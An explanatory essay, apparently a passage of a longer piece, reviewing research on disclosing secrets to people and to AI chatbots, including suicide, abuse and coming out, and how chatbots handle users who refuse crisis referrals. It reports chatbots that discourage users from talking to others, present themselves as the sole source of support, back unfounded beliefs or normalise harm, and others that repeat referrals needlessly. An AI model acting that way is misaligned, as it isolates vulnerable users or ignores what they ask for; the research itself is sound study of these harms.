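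However, people who talked to a human stranger came away thinking human listeners were much less judgmental than they had expected, by 1.23 points. Those who talked to an AI also found it less judgmental than expected, but only by 0.52 points, having expected little judgment to begin with. The strangers had been told to be supportive, so they were kinder than some real listeners would be. Still, talking to a person can correct an exaggerated fear of other people in a way that talking to an AI mostly can't.

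### Companion users who disclose the most

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters. They asked how willing users were to disclose personal matters to chatbots, how many close contacts they had, and about their well-being, including mood, loneliness and satisfaction with life.

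About 12% said they used the app mainly for companionship. Among everyone else, people who disclosed more had very slightly higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.08, barely statistically significant). Among the companionship users, those who disclosed more had lower well-being (a coefficient of about −0.30).

Zhang and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the link between confiding in a companion and unhappiness. The first, which would support steering, is that heavy users may get into the habit of turning to chatbots instead of people, and that disclosing to something with no life of its own to share may bring less benefit than disclosing to a person. The second is that unhappy people may seek companionship from chatbots and have more to tell them. The conversations that 237 of the users donated fit the second explanation. Those with the most disclosure were mainly about emotional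 distress, and 18% of them involved suicidal thoughts, which are unlikely to have been caused by telling a chatbot about them.

The analysis of disclosure also did not adjust for how many close contacts people had. In the same data, people with fewer contacts disclosed more to chatbots and had much lower well-being, so isolation could explain some of the link between disclosure and lower well-being. That link was weaker and no longer significant when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from users' own descriptions of the relationship, which classed about half the sample as companionship users.

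The study is a useful warning that the people who confide most in a companion may be struggling, but it can't show that confiding caused this. It also didn't measure whether they had told anyone else, so it can't distinguish someone who tells a companion and a sister from someone who tells only the companion.

### Months of telling only an AI

It is fairly well established that people can feel better and more understood after telling a chatbot about something upsetting, especially if they wanted to talk to a chatbot. But Ho and her colleagues found relief immediately after one conversation, and Shi and colleagues measured satisfaction after five minutes of chat. No study seems to have followed people who have told a serious secret only to an AI to see how often it comes to mind six months later. Shi and colleagues ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, but it measured whom people would rather talk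 to, not whether their secrets bothered them less.

The relief might last if it comes from feeling able to cope, because a few good conversations could leave someone with a plan and less need to think about the secret. Or it might wear off by the next evening, so that the user comes back and tells the same story again. Slepian reports that thinking about the present and future helps people with a secret more than rehashing the past does, so nightly retelling could turn into rumination. He also notes that a confidant can become an unwanted reminder of the secret. An assistant with memory could become one too, if it asks about a user's drinking when he only wanted help with a spreadsheet.

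Relief can also last while the problem gets worse. The married man might stop dwelling on his drinking but keep drinking. The patient might feel calm enough by Thursday to tell the therapist, once again, that things are going better. But there is nothing wrong with the sixteen-year-old that needs fixing, and if he mainly has to get through two more years at home, relief may be most of what he wants from an assistant.

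## When telling other people helps and when it backfires

If the married man told his wife about his drinking, she could watch how much he drinks, but she could also leave him. Studies of people who told others about an illness, an assault, their sexuality or thoughts of suicide give some idea of what to expect.

### The disclosure processes model

In 2010 the psychologists Stephenie Chaudoir and Jeffrey Fisher published the disclosure processes model, which is meant to explain when telling someone about a concealable stigma benefits the person who tells. Other researchers have since applied it to conditions including HIV, psychosis and bowel disease.

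The model starts with the person's goal. An approach goal is to gain something good, such as a closer marriage or practical help, while an avoidance goal is to prevent something bad, such as a row or a rejection. Avoidance goals often keep people quiet but can also lead them to tell someone. *Why U.S. science and engineering undergraduates who struggle with mental health* gives the example of revealing a condition to explain poor performance in advance.

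The goal then affects the conversation. If the married man wants his wife's help, he will probably tell her plainly and say what he needs. If he mainly wants her to stop asking about the empty bottles, he may mutter that he has been overdoing it a bit, and she may not realise he is confessing. This is one reason the model predicts warmer responses for people with approach goals.

After she responds, the disclosure can change his life in three ways. He can stop hiding the drinking from her, which is a relief even if she says little. She may support him, though that depends almost entirely on how she takes the news. Knowing about the drinking may also change how she behaves. For example, she might stop buying wine or tell her mother. Chaudoir and Fisher call these alleviation of inhibition, social support and changes in social information, and they trace the effects on the person, the relationship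 and the wider community.

Magsamen-Conrad (2019) notes that in models of disclosure, the decision to tell consistently depends on the response a person expects, which past responses help to shape. A bad first experience can therefore put someone off telling anybody else, so whom they tell first matters a great deal.

The model's weakest part is its claim about goals. A man with a kind wife has good reason to be hopeful, so his approach goal may be a sign that he has a good listener rather than a cause of the good outcome.

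### Reactions to sexual assault survivors

A review by Sarah Ullman, summarised in *Will you be there for me?*, found that between 67% and 80% of survivors tell somebody, usually a relative or friend. Most get at least one positive reaction. But many tell more than one person, and a friend's kindness doesn't necessarily make up for a mother asking why her daughter was out so late.

Bad reactions seem to do harm more reliably than good reactions help. *What Survivors of Sexual Violence Want When Disclosing Their Experiences* reports that survivors were more distressed if people blamed them or tried to make their decisions for them. Some studies found fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress among survivors who got emotional or practical support, but others found no difference in distress.

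These are correlations, and a survivor in a very bad state may be harder to comfort or may remember people as colder than they were. Bad reactions might also just be a sign that someone has unsupportive friends. But *Social reactions to disclosure and perceived social support* found that reactions and general support were each independently linked with mental health in the six months after an assault, so the reaction itself seems to matter too.

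*Being Silenced* (Courtney Ahrens, 2006) shows how a bad reaction can stop people from talking at all. Ahrens studied eight rape survivors who had told someone and then said nothing more for a long time. Unhelpful professionals made them doubt that telling anyone else was worth it, and friends and relatives reinforced their self-blame. Some came away unsure whether they had been raped. The woman whose partner hits her is already asking whether last weekend counts as abuse, so a friend who tells her that all couples fight could do a lot of damage.

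Survivors say it helps when people listen without judging, offer something practical, such as a lift or childcare, and let survivors make their own decisions. A well-meaning brother who rings the police without asking would be taking one of those decisions away.

### Reactions to suicidal thoughts

In *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,074 people in five states who had at some time thought about suicide. The 812 who had told someone rated each kind of listener from 1 (extremely harmful) to 5 (extremely helpful), with 3 as neutral.

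| Listener | People who told them | Average rating | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 132 | 4.31 | 0.88 |
| Psychiatrist | 143 | 3.99 | 1.08 |
| Partner | 325 | 3.83 | 1.04 |
| Friend | 277 | 3.78 | 0.98 |
| Parent | 171 | 3.52 | 1.25 |

Every average rating is above the neutral point and several are close to "somewhat helpful", so Rodriguez and colleagues seem too gloomy when they describe most listeners as neither helpful nor harmful on average. The ratings of parents vary most, and their average and spread imply that at least about one in ten of these people rated telling a parent as harmful.

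People rated mental health professionals higher overall than friends and family (4.01 against 3.74). But the 210 people who had told both kinds of listener rated them about equally, at 4.03 and 3.92, so the overall gap may have more to do with who tells whom than with the listeners themselves. The ratings also leave out the 250 people who had told nobody, who may have had worse listeners to choose from.

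Interviews show more clearly what a harmful reaction is like. A participant in *Understanding ambivalence in help-seeking for suicidal people with comorbid depression* lay in a heap on the ground outside the house while two sisters and a brother watched and laughed. Researchers interviewed 27 Australian women aged 18 to 24 who had harmed themselves for *How Do Young Women Perceive Adult Responses*. Many had told adults who responded with anger, silence or tears, or who made light of it, and a bad response could lead to more self-harm.

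Not all of these adults were callous. Barth (2018), a thesis on disclosing mental illness at work, cites evidence that people are often unsure how to respond. A father may go silent because he is afraid of saying the wrong thing, but his daughter can't tell that from his silence.

Other people get what they hoped for from telling someone. Nine of those interviewed for *From emotion regulation to suicide-specific coping* had told someone they trusted about suicidal thoughts or urges, to get relief and to feel that somebody saw the state they were in. They often did this while still undecided about whether to live, and despite shame and fear of being a burden.

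### Coming out to parents

*The Worst Part Was Coming Back Home and Feeling Like Crying* describes American research, mostly from the 1990s and 2000s, on young lesbian, gay and bisexual people. About a third had parents who reacted well when they came out, about a third had parents who reacted badly, and about a third had still not told at least one parent by their late teens or early twenties. Bad reactions usually meant denial, silence or distance, and sometimes verbal or physical abuse. Parents tended to become slightly more accepting with time. Attitudes have changed a good deal since then, but in a British survey of 5,375 LGBT people cited in *Sleep problems among sexual minorities*, only 46% said they could be open with their family about their sexual orientation.

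Rejection seems to do lasting harm. *A Prospective Study Examining the Consequences of Family Rejection* (Xu, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) followed 285 LGBTQ Americans aged 15 to 18 who were out to at least one relative. Those who reported more rejection at the start had become more depressed and less hopeful about their future about five and a half months later. Their scores for violence suffered from a dating partner were 42% higher for each extra point of rejection on a scale from 0 to 3. These results account for how the teenagers were doing at the start. Rejection did not predict drinking.

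All of these teenagers had told someone in the family, so the study can't show whether the rejected ones would have been better off keeping quiet. It probably also missed the worst cases, because teenagers whose parents have thrown them out are unlikely to have the reliable internet and safe place needed to join its nine online sessions.

*Research on alcohol and other drug (AOD) use among sexual minority women* describes a 2002 Massachusetts survey by Rothman and colleagues that did include people who had not come out. Of the lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents, 73% had told their parents, and two-thirds of those felt adequately supported. Among lesbian and bisexual women who had told their parents, those with unsupportive parents were more than 11 times as likely to have ever used illegal drugs as those with supportive parents. But not telling parents was also linked to drug use, with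 an odds ratio of 12 for use in the past month. Ratios this large may rest on small numbers, and the survey can't show what caused what. Still, women who told their parents and got support seem to have done best.

Many teenagers appear to choose whom to tell with this in mind. In *The Relationship Between Family Dynamics and Help-Seeking and Disclosure of Adolescent Self-Harm*, young people from more troubled families were no less likely than others to tell someone about suicidal thoughts, but they were less likely to tell a relative rather than someone outside the family (odds ratio 0.82).

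### When the news reaches a violent partner

OHTN's *Rapid Review #9* (2009) lists lost jobs, discrimination and violence among the possible results of telling people that one has HIV. Retaliation by an abusive partner is harder to count, because a woman whose partner punishes her for talking is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about it. The complaints about mandatory reports in Lippy and colleagues' hotline survey provide only limited evidence of how often this happens.

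This danger exists even when the listener is kind. A sympathetic neighbour may speak to the partner about the abuse, or mention the bruises to someone who knows him. Most of the research on reactions is about how the listener treated the person who told them, but for this woman, who hears about it next matters at least as much.

### What the trials of Honest, Open, Proud add

The strongest trials in this field are of Honest, Open, Proud, the group programme meant to help people with mental illness decide whether to tell others. They test the effect of that help rather than the effect of telling.

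Rüsch and Kösters explain that the programme treats secrecy as a matter of degree. At one extreme, people avoid company so that nobody finds out. Others see people but keep the secret, tell a chosen few, or stop hiding it from anyone. At the other extreme, they actively publicise their experience. Participants also learn to gauge someone's attitude before revealing anything about themselves. A woman might mention a television series about someone with a mental illness and see whether a colleague responds with contempt.

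Rüsch and Kösters pooled five randomised trials and found that the clearest benefit was a reduction in stigma stress, the feeling that the harm from stigma is more than one can cope with. It was half a standard deviation lower at the end of the programme, a medium-sized effect. Three or four weeks later, the effect was somewhat smaller and no longer statistically significant. There was little change in depression.

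In the much larger German trial that Rüsch and colleagues published in June 2026, the effect on stigma stress lasted. The difference, which arose mainly because people felt better able to cope, was 0.52 standard deviations after six weeks and 0.41 after six months. Depression scores were 1.59 points lower on a 27-point scale after six weeks and 0.88 lower after six months, which is too little to matter much clinically. Shame, quality of life and social inclusion had improved at six weeks, but by six months the differences were no longer significant.

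Participants knew which group they were in, and the comparison group got only its usual care. Some of the benefit may have come from spending eight hours with others who had been through the same thing. The trial supports helping people decide whether to tell someone, but it can't show that those who told did better than those who decided against it. Rüsch and Kösters would count either choice as a success. They use a Glasgow group leader's phrase, "empowered non-disclosure", for silence that doesn't come from shame.

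Studies suggest that whether openness helps depends on the listener. Rüsch and Kösters cite research on unemployed people with mental illness in which those more willing to disclose it while looking for work were less likely to have a job six months later. Yet people who were more comfortable telling family and friends later had a better quality of life. In *Attitudes towards disclosing a mental illness*, the correlation with later quality of life was 0.53 for attitudes to telling family and only 0.18, not statistically significant, for telling people at work or in education. These findings concern readiness to tell rather than actual telling, and people with kind families have good reason to be readier. But the difference between family and work makes sense, because an employer can turn an applicant down without giving the real reason and often has little to offer in return.

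### People often expect worse reactions than they get

Anticipated stigma is a prediction, and people's predictions about conversations tend to be too pessimistic. *Overly Shallow?* (Michael Kardas, Amit Kumar and Nicholas Epley, 2022) reports experiments in which strangers discussed personal topics, such as a time they had cried in front of another person. Participants expected the conversations to be more awkward than they were and expected to feel less connected afterwards than they did, partly because they underestimated how much the other person would care about what they said.

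In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* (2022), Xuan Zhao and Epley similarly found that people who needed help underestimated how willing others would be to give it and how good helping would make them feel, and overestimated the inconvenience. In one experiment, visitors to a public garden asked strangers to take their photograph. A son who hides his depression to avoid burdening his parents may be making the same mistake, and they may be much more upset to learn that he kept it from them.

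But a stranger needs only ten seconds to take a photograph, whereas supporting a suicidal son may disrupt his parents' sleep for months. His estimate of the burden could therefore be quite accurate, even if he is wrong about whether they would want to take it on.

Kardas, Kumar and Epley studied something closer to real secrets in *Let It Go* (2024), where some people revealed negative information they had been hiding. Their listeners judged them less harshly than the speakers had expected. This is encouraging for the married man, who is hiding something bad about himself from someone he believes is kind.

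These studies are less useful to the sixteen-year-old. People who agree to reveal a secret in a study can choose one they can bear to tell, and few would choose one that might make them lose their home. Their listeners have also agreed to take part, and usually give their opinion of the person right away. Parents can act on what they hear for years afterward, so a father who hugs his son that evening may still take away his phone the next morning.

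The experiments also measure average errors, and a person can be too pessimistic and still be right to keep quiet. Suppose the boy thinks there is a 60% chance his parents would throw him out, and the true chance is 20%. He has badly misjudged them, but a 20% chance of losing his home is still a very good reason to wait.

### What this means for the four cases

Across these studies, the listener makes the most difference. The next strongest evidence is for letting the person who tells stay in control. There is less evidence about purpose and timing. The case for being able to leave rests mostly on common sense, because researchers seldom study people who can't get away from the listener.

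The married man has the best prospects. He says his wife is kind, and he can leave the house for a night if the conversation goes badly. He should tell her in order to ask for her help, not just to end her suspicions. He should choose a time when he is sober and they aren't arguing. Booking a doctor's appointment first would also help, because he could tell her about that as well as the problem. A young man with psychosis in *I Didn’t Want the Psychotic Thing to Get Out to Anyone* did something similar when he let new acquaintances see him functioning well before he told them.

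He can choose which details to give her, but leaving out the two years of lying would be risky. If she found out later, she would have been deceived twice, the second time in a conversation that was supposed to be honest.

There is little direct evidence about drinkers like him. Cowie and Diamond (2020), in *Disclosure to healthcare providers as a factor in alcohol abstinence*, surveyed 154 American adults and found that those who had told parents, children or employers about their recovery had gone longer without alcohol. But they may have told people because they had been abstinent for a long time, since someone who has been sober for eight years has a much easier story to tell than someone who drank last night. Researchers in Connecticut are piloting a disclosure programme for people recovering from opioid addiction, with a five-year grant of about $3.75 million (UConn Today, *‘Disclosing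 Recovery’ Offers Roadmap for Conversations about Opioid Use*, 2024).

The sixteen-year-old should not tell his parents while he depends on them for a home. In a few years he may have an income and a home of his own, and the same reaction from them would hurt without making him homeless. Until then, he would do better to confide in someone outside the family. Mentioning a gay character on television and seeing how people react could help him find that person. He should be careful about trying this at home, because it might make his parents suspicious, and he already knows their views from what they have said.

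For the woman whose partner hits her, telling someone is worth the risk if it gets her something she needs, such as a place to stay or an accurate answer about what is happening to her. A domestic violence advocate is still the safest person to tell first. She should avoid social media, where her partner could read the post. In *“Reclaiming the Narrative” of Sexual Violence Disclosures on Social Media*, survivors who had posted their stories described losing control of them and suffering setbacks after hostile replies.

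The patient's therapist is the kind of listener people tend to rate highly. Psychologists scored 4.31 in Rodriguez and colleagues' survey, though the ratings came from people who had chosen to tell them and may have been less afraid of the consequences. The patient's aim should be to get treatment for the right problem rather than to confess, since the therapist is now treating someone who is supposedly improving. The patient should bring it up early in the session, when there is time to talk about what happens next.

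The fear of forced treatment is harder to dismiss. Participants in the German trial had received their first diagnosis an average of 14 years earlier, and 19% had been through at least one compulsory admission. Most had not, and many of the participants had much more severe illnesses than this patient may have. But a compulsory admission would take away the patient's ability to leave, and careful wording can't rule it out. If the patient is close to acting on the thoughts, staying silent is riskier than telling the therapist, because the therapist won't know to do anything before the next appointment.

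## What happens after an assistant recommends human help

If a patient who hides suicidal thoughts from a therapist mentions them to an assistant, the assistant will almost certainly recommend a therapist or a crisis line. The patient probably already knows about both and is talking to the assistant to avoid them. The recommendation helps only if the patient contacts somebody, and it could do harm if the patient feels sent away.

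### What chatbots do when the user says no

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies that September for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. The mildest was a wish never to wake up, and the most severe was an intention to die that day. Whenever a chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

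All 2,550 conversations included a referral, nearly always in the first reply. After that, the chatbots differed widely from one another. Eight of the 17 stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. But in 27% of all conversations, the chatbot was still recommending it after the tenth refusal. The table covers five of the chatbots. Its first three columns of figures show the share of replies while the user was refusing help, and the last shows the share of conversations.

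| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked what made it hard to seek help | Raised the referral again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 89.3% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

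Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral and rarely asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral after the user refused once, but it asked about safety in every reply. It raised the referral again later in three-quarters of conversations. Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is worrying if assistants keep people from telling others.

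The chatbots rarely asked why the user was refusing. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside support, only 173 (2%) asked what made getting help difficult. Ursula Whiteside criticized a much older version of ChatGPT for the same omission in its conversations with Sophie Rottenberg.

How long a chatbot kept recommending help depended more on the chatbot than on the severity of the disclosure. On average, the chatbots continued through 4.3 refusals when the user intended to die and 3.0 when the user only wished to be dead. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped after fewer refusals.

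These tests used the models without the extra instructions and safety features that a company may add to its app. The simulated user also never wavered or gave reasons for refusing, as a real person might. A simulation can't show whether a person is better off with a chatbot that keeps recommending human help or one that stops.

### Why people already in treatment turn to AI

The fullest account of real users comes from Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*. They started with 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities, written between January 2023 and January 2026. An automated filter picked out 2,008 posts that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress. Two researchers, one trained in clinical psychology and the other in computer science, read 100 of these closely and categorized what people wrote about why they turned to AI, what it did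 and how they felt afterwards. They refined the categories on further posts, 230 in all.

Three researchers then labelled the same posts separately and often disagreed about which category applied. The categories are therefore a poor guide to how common each experience is, but they gave the team a good list of things to ask about.

The team then surveyed 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had recent mental health problems. About half had had suicidal thoughts in that year. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Respondents could choose more than one reason for turning to AI instead of a person.

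| Reason | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Feared judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional help | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional help soon enough | 29.2% |
| Thought the problem was not serious enough | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

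The survey offered more reasons involving other people than reasons involving cost or waiting, which may exaggerate the contrast. Even so, the answers suggest why a standard referral often fails to address people's reasons. It tells them that help exists, but most of this group already knew that because they were getting some. Someone who thinks the problem is too minor needs to hear that it isn't. A phone number also doesn't help with the fear of one participant, who looks after a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that nobody would be there to watch him if she or he were hospitalized.

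Three-quarters of participants often or very often found their conversations with chatbots helpful or a relief, and only 3% often found them harmful. But 54% had at some point seen a chatbot encourage or normalise something harmful, discourage them from talking to other people, or back up an unfounded belief. That included 19 of the 21 participants who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. So a user who is advised to seek human help in one conversation may be given a reason not to in another.

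### Whether people who get a referral contact anyone

Of the 202 participants, 89.1% said a chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support. Varadarajan and colleagues report that 97.9% of them approved of this, though the figure probably includes people who said it depended on the situation. But the suggestion had no detectable link with contacting a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no difference).

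Referrals may still be useful despite this result. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 1.86, so the true link could be anything from 34% lower odds to 86% higher odds. Only about 22 people had never received such a suggestion, which may have made a difference harder to detect.

Users were more likely to contact a trusted person when the assistant had suggested a friend, relative or peer (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). That suggestion was also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than a suggestion of professional help was. This could be because a friend is easier to text at night than a professional and may then help the user find a therapist.

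A chatbot may also suggest a friend mainly to users who have mentioned a good one, and those users are more likely to contact a friend anyway. Or a woman may text her sister first, tell the chatbot about it, and then read that her sister sounds like someone to keep talking to. Participants recalled up to a year of conversations in a single survey, and nobody recorded whether the advice or the contact came first.

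Similar problems could hide a benefit from professional referrals. Chatbots probably give these referrals most often to people in the worst state, who may find it hardest to call someone. Participants' poor memory might affect the results, but it doesn't easily explain why the results differed between the two kinds of suggestion, because participants answered both questions on the same scale. To find out whether the advice works, researchers would have to vary it at random and then check whom people contacted.

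The result is still a good reason for an assistant to consider people other than professionals. "Is there anyone you'd feel all right texting tonight?" is easy to ask, and a user can say no. The question would be a bad one for the sixteen-year-old if it led him to text his cousin.

### How many people click or call

Search engines can provide firmer evidence, because they record what people do. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) ran an advertisement for the American suicide hotline for 16 days in 2019, targeting searches for phrases related to suicide. Google showed the advertisement 16,505 times, and people clicked on it 664 times. There were 101 calls to the hotline, about one for every 163 times it appeared.

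The true uptake was probably higher, because one person may have seen the advertisement several times before calling. Google also tends to show a banner with the hotline's number above the results for such searches, and some people may have called after seeing the banner.

In 2022 the team advertised a website in Australia that offered stories from people who had been suicidal, calming activities and links to services. People clicked on 6.3% of the advertisements that appeared after a search for help, such as "suicide help", and 3.5% of those that appeared after a plain statement, such as "I want to die". Someone who tells an assistant about suicidal thoughts without asking for help from people may be more like the people who made plain statements. But those in that group who clicked were the most likely to use the site.

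Click rates are even lower among people with a lot to hide. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied the warning that Google displays when someone searches for sexual images of children. Three of the researchers work for Google. The warning used to mostly explain how to report such images, but since February 2025 it has mostly emphasised confidential help for people worried about their own behaviour. Across nine countries, 0.73% of search sessions included a click on one of the help services.

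In the United Kingdom, where the old warning already had a helpline button, the rate rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. Google introduced the change for everyone at once, so something else may have contributed. Still, a rise that large suggests that the wording and position of a referral can matter even to people with strong reasons to stay hidden. But the low rate is a poor guide to what someone who volunteers a secret to an assistant would do, because many of these searchers were not looking for help and their secret involves the abuse of children.

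In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Just over half had never contacted a helpline. Only three said they were always or often likely to contact one, while 60% said the same of a chatbot. Referrals from people often go unused too. According to the 2026 review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, 44% of suicidal or crisis callers whom an American helpline referred to mental health care went on to use it.

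Small differences in uptake matter because so many people are involved. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which was 1.2 million people at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania was 0.07%, or 560,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million, so the first group would now be about 1.35 million if the share has not changed.

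One call for every 163 people in that group would be about 8,000 calls a week. This is only an illustration, since advice in the middle of a conversation may work much better or worse than an advertisement. A company can measure part of this directly by counting how many users tap its crisis links. California will require companies to report the number of referrals, but that number could keep rising even if nobody used them.

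### Whether urging people backfires

People sometimes resist advice they might otherwise have agreed with because they feel pushed. Psychologists call this reactance. If reactance is strong among people who chose an AI to avoid humans, repeating a referral could make them less likely to follow it.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, found plenty of annoyance when chatbots decline to engage with a request or redirect the conversation, often with advice to seek help. They surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

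One man mentioned in passing that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot told him to speak to a doctor. He called this "infantilizing" because he had a telephone and knew that doctors existed. He also began to wonder what the system would do with the information, since it no longer seemed to be on his side. A woman avoided 988, the American crisis line, because a call could bring the police to her door and the line had once checked her location, so being given the number was a reason for her to stop talking.

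But another man, who was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to get help, later thought the advice had been right and wished he had listened sooner. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. His case shows that people can come to value a referral they first resented, especially if the help is easy to reach.

Survey participants also rated examples from news reports and Reddit on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral 4. The examples leaned towards bad experiences, so these ratings probably make chatbots look worse than they are.

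The professionals mostly defended referrals. One thought a chatbot could respond safely to a crisis only by deferring to humans, because nobody knows how a user will take anything else it writes. Another admitted that giving somebody only a crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them". She suggested offering two services, such as 988 and a text line, and asking which the user would be more likely to try, so that the user still has a choice. This would suit people who dislike pressure but wouldn't reassure the woman who fears the police.

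People at greater risk seem less eager for referrals. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it. The most popular reply acknowledged this and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed about immediately connecting the person to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

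The team used the rankings to score how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff over further conversation. Scores can range from −3 to 3, and a positive score means the person preferred resources or a handoff. The average was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with any, and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk.

The fall is worrying because the people who may most need human help were the least keen to be referred to it. But a score of 0.07 means that, on average, the people at highest risk neither favored nor opposed referrals much. They were also ranking replies to an imagined message, and might choose differently in a real crisis.

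None of this measures how much pressure changes behaviour. The six people Tang and colleagues interviewed described how they felt, and a simulated user can't get annoyed. A proper test of reactance would randomly assign people to more or less insistent advice and count how many in each group got help.

Until there is a clear answer, one plain referral seems sensible because users widely approve of it, but repeating it ten times is hard to justify. Most participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' study had received generic or repetitive replies, and 64% of those people thought a chatbot should not reply that way. Such replies were also linked with worse outcomes after conversations. Repetition is easier to justify when somebody intends to die today, because annoying them is then a much smaller risk than dropping the subject.

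### Telling users about the limits in advance

Some of the anger may come from surprise. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed thought of ChatGPT as a friend and felt that a friend shouldn't limit the conversation. Users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain what they can't do before people come to rely on them. Psychologists and counsellors often give this kind of explanation at the first appointment.

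Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, tested two such messages in a randomised experiment with 768 college students. Each student read a description of an imaginary university chatbot that offered information and reassurance. Some descriptions included a promise that the chatbot would collect little personal information and protect it. Some included a warning that the chatbot could not replace diagnosis, therapy or emergency care, and that users should contact professionals if their distress was severe. The students then rated how much they agreed with statements about the chatbot and themselves, on a scale from 1 to 5.

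| Description of the chatbot | Intention to seek professional help | Risk of relying on it too much |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 3.34 | 3.10 |
| Privacy assurance only | 3.39 | 3.03 |
| Warning only | 3.77 | 2.66 |
| Both messages | 3.96 | 2.42 |

The warning clearly raised people's intention to seek professional help, while the privacy assurance alone barely changed it. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a chatbot can state its limits without discouraging people from seeing professionals.

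However, the warning told students to contact professionals when distress is severe, and the questionnaire then asked whether they would do roughly that, so some may have repeated what they had just read. The students were also only imagining a chatbot, and few were probably imagining a secret they had never told anyone. A student who fears that her parents will hear about her depression might agree with every statement and still tell nobody. Many assistants also could not truthfully give such a strong privacy assurance.

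The experiment tested only warnings about an assistant's limits, such as "I can't provide therapy," which give a frightened user no new reason to hide anything. An assistant may also have to warn that "staff may read this," which does give the user a reason. Survivors of partner violence often changed their story after hearing that a listener would have to report it.

### Answering the reason someone gives

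A referral may work better if it addresses what is stopping the user from seeking help. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested this in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, using Koko, a mental health app that employed one of them. When the app classified users as being in crisis, it gave some of them short explanations meant to correct misconceptions about crisis services, which increased the use of those services by 23%.

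A later Dutch trial was less encouraging. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the national suicide prevention helpline. Most score high, but fewer than one in ten go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people with severe suicidal thoughts who showed little interest in making contact. They randomly assigned them to two groups, then asked everyone why they might not want to talk to a counsellor.

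One group got the helpline's usual advice, while the other got a message that addressed the reason they had chosen, with a quotation from someone who had sought help and two from counsellors. The most common reason, which 27% chose, was that their problems were not serious enough. Another 21% thought the helpline couldn't help, 19% were scared to talk about their feelings, and 11% were scared that people would find out.

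Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who got the tailored message followed the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who got the usual advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. An increase as large as the one on Koko would have raised the rate from 35.7% to about 44%, and the Dutch results make an effect of that size unlikely. People who got the tailored message said they were more likely to contact the helpline later. Their average rating was 2.78 out of 5, compared with 2.55 for the usual advice. Nobody could check whether they did contact it, because the service is anonymous.

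In both groups, though, about a third of the people who were reluctant at first followed the link, far more than the one in ten who normally reach the contact page. Being asked for a reason may have made them think again, whatever reply they got. But they had also volunteered for a study and had to choose at the end between a button for the helpline and a button to leave, and either of these may explain the higher rate. Van der Burgt and colleagues had no group that skipped the question, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

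The tailored messages were fixed texts, one for each reason, but an assistant can ask what lies behind the reason. For the participant whose husband has Alzheimer's, a generic referral would be "Please contact a mental health professional or call 988." A better one would be "You're worried that nobody would look after him if you went into hospital. Who has stayed with him before, even for an afternoon?" The assistant could then help find emergency respite care and suggest asking a doctor what treatment is possible without a hospital stay. It is reasonable to expect this to work better than giving the number alone, but the Dutch result is a reason not to assume it will.

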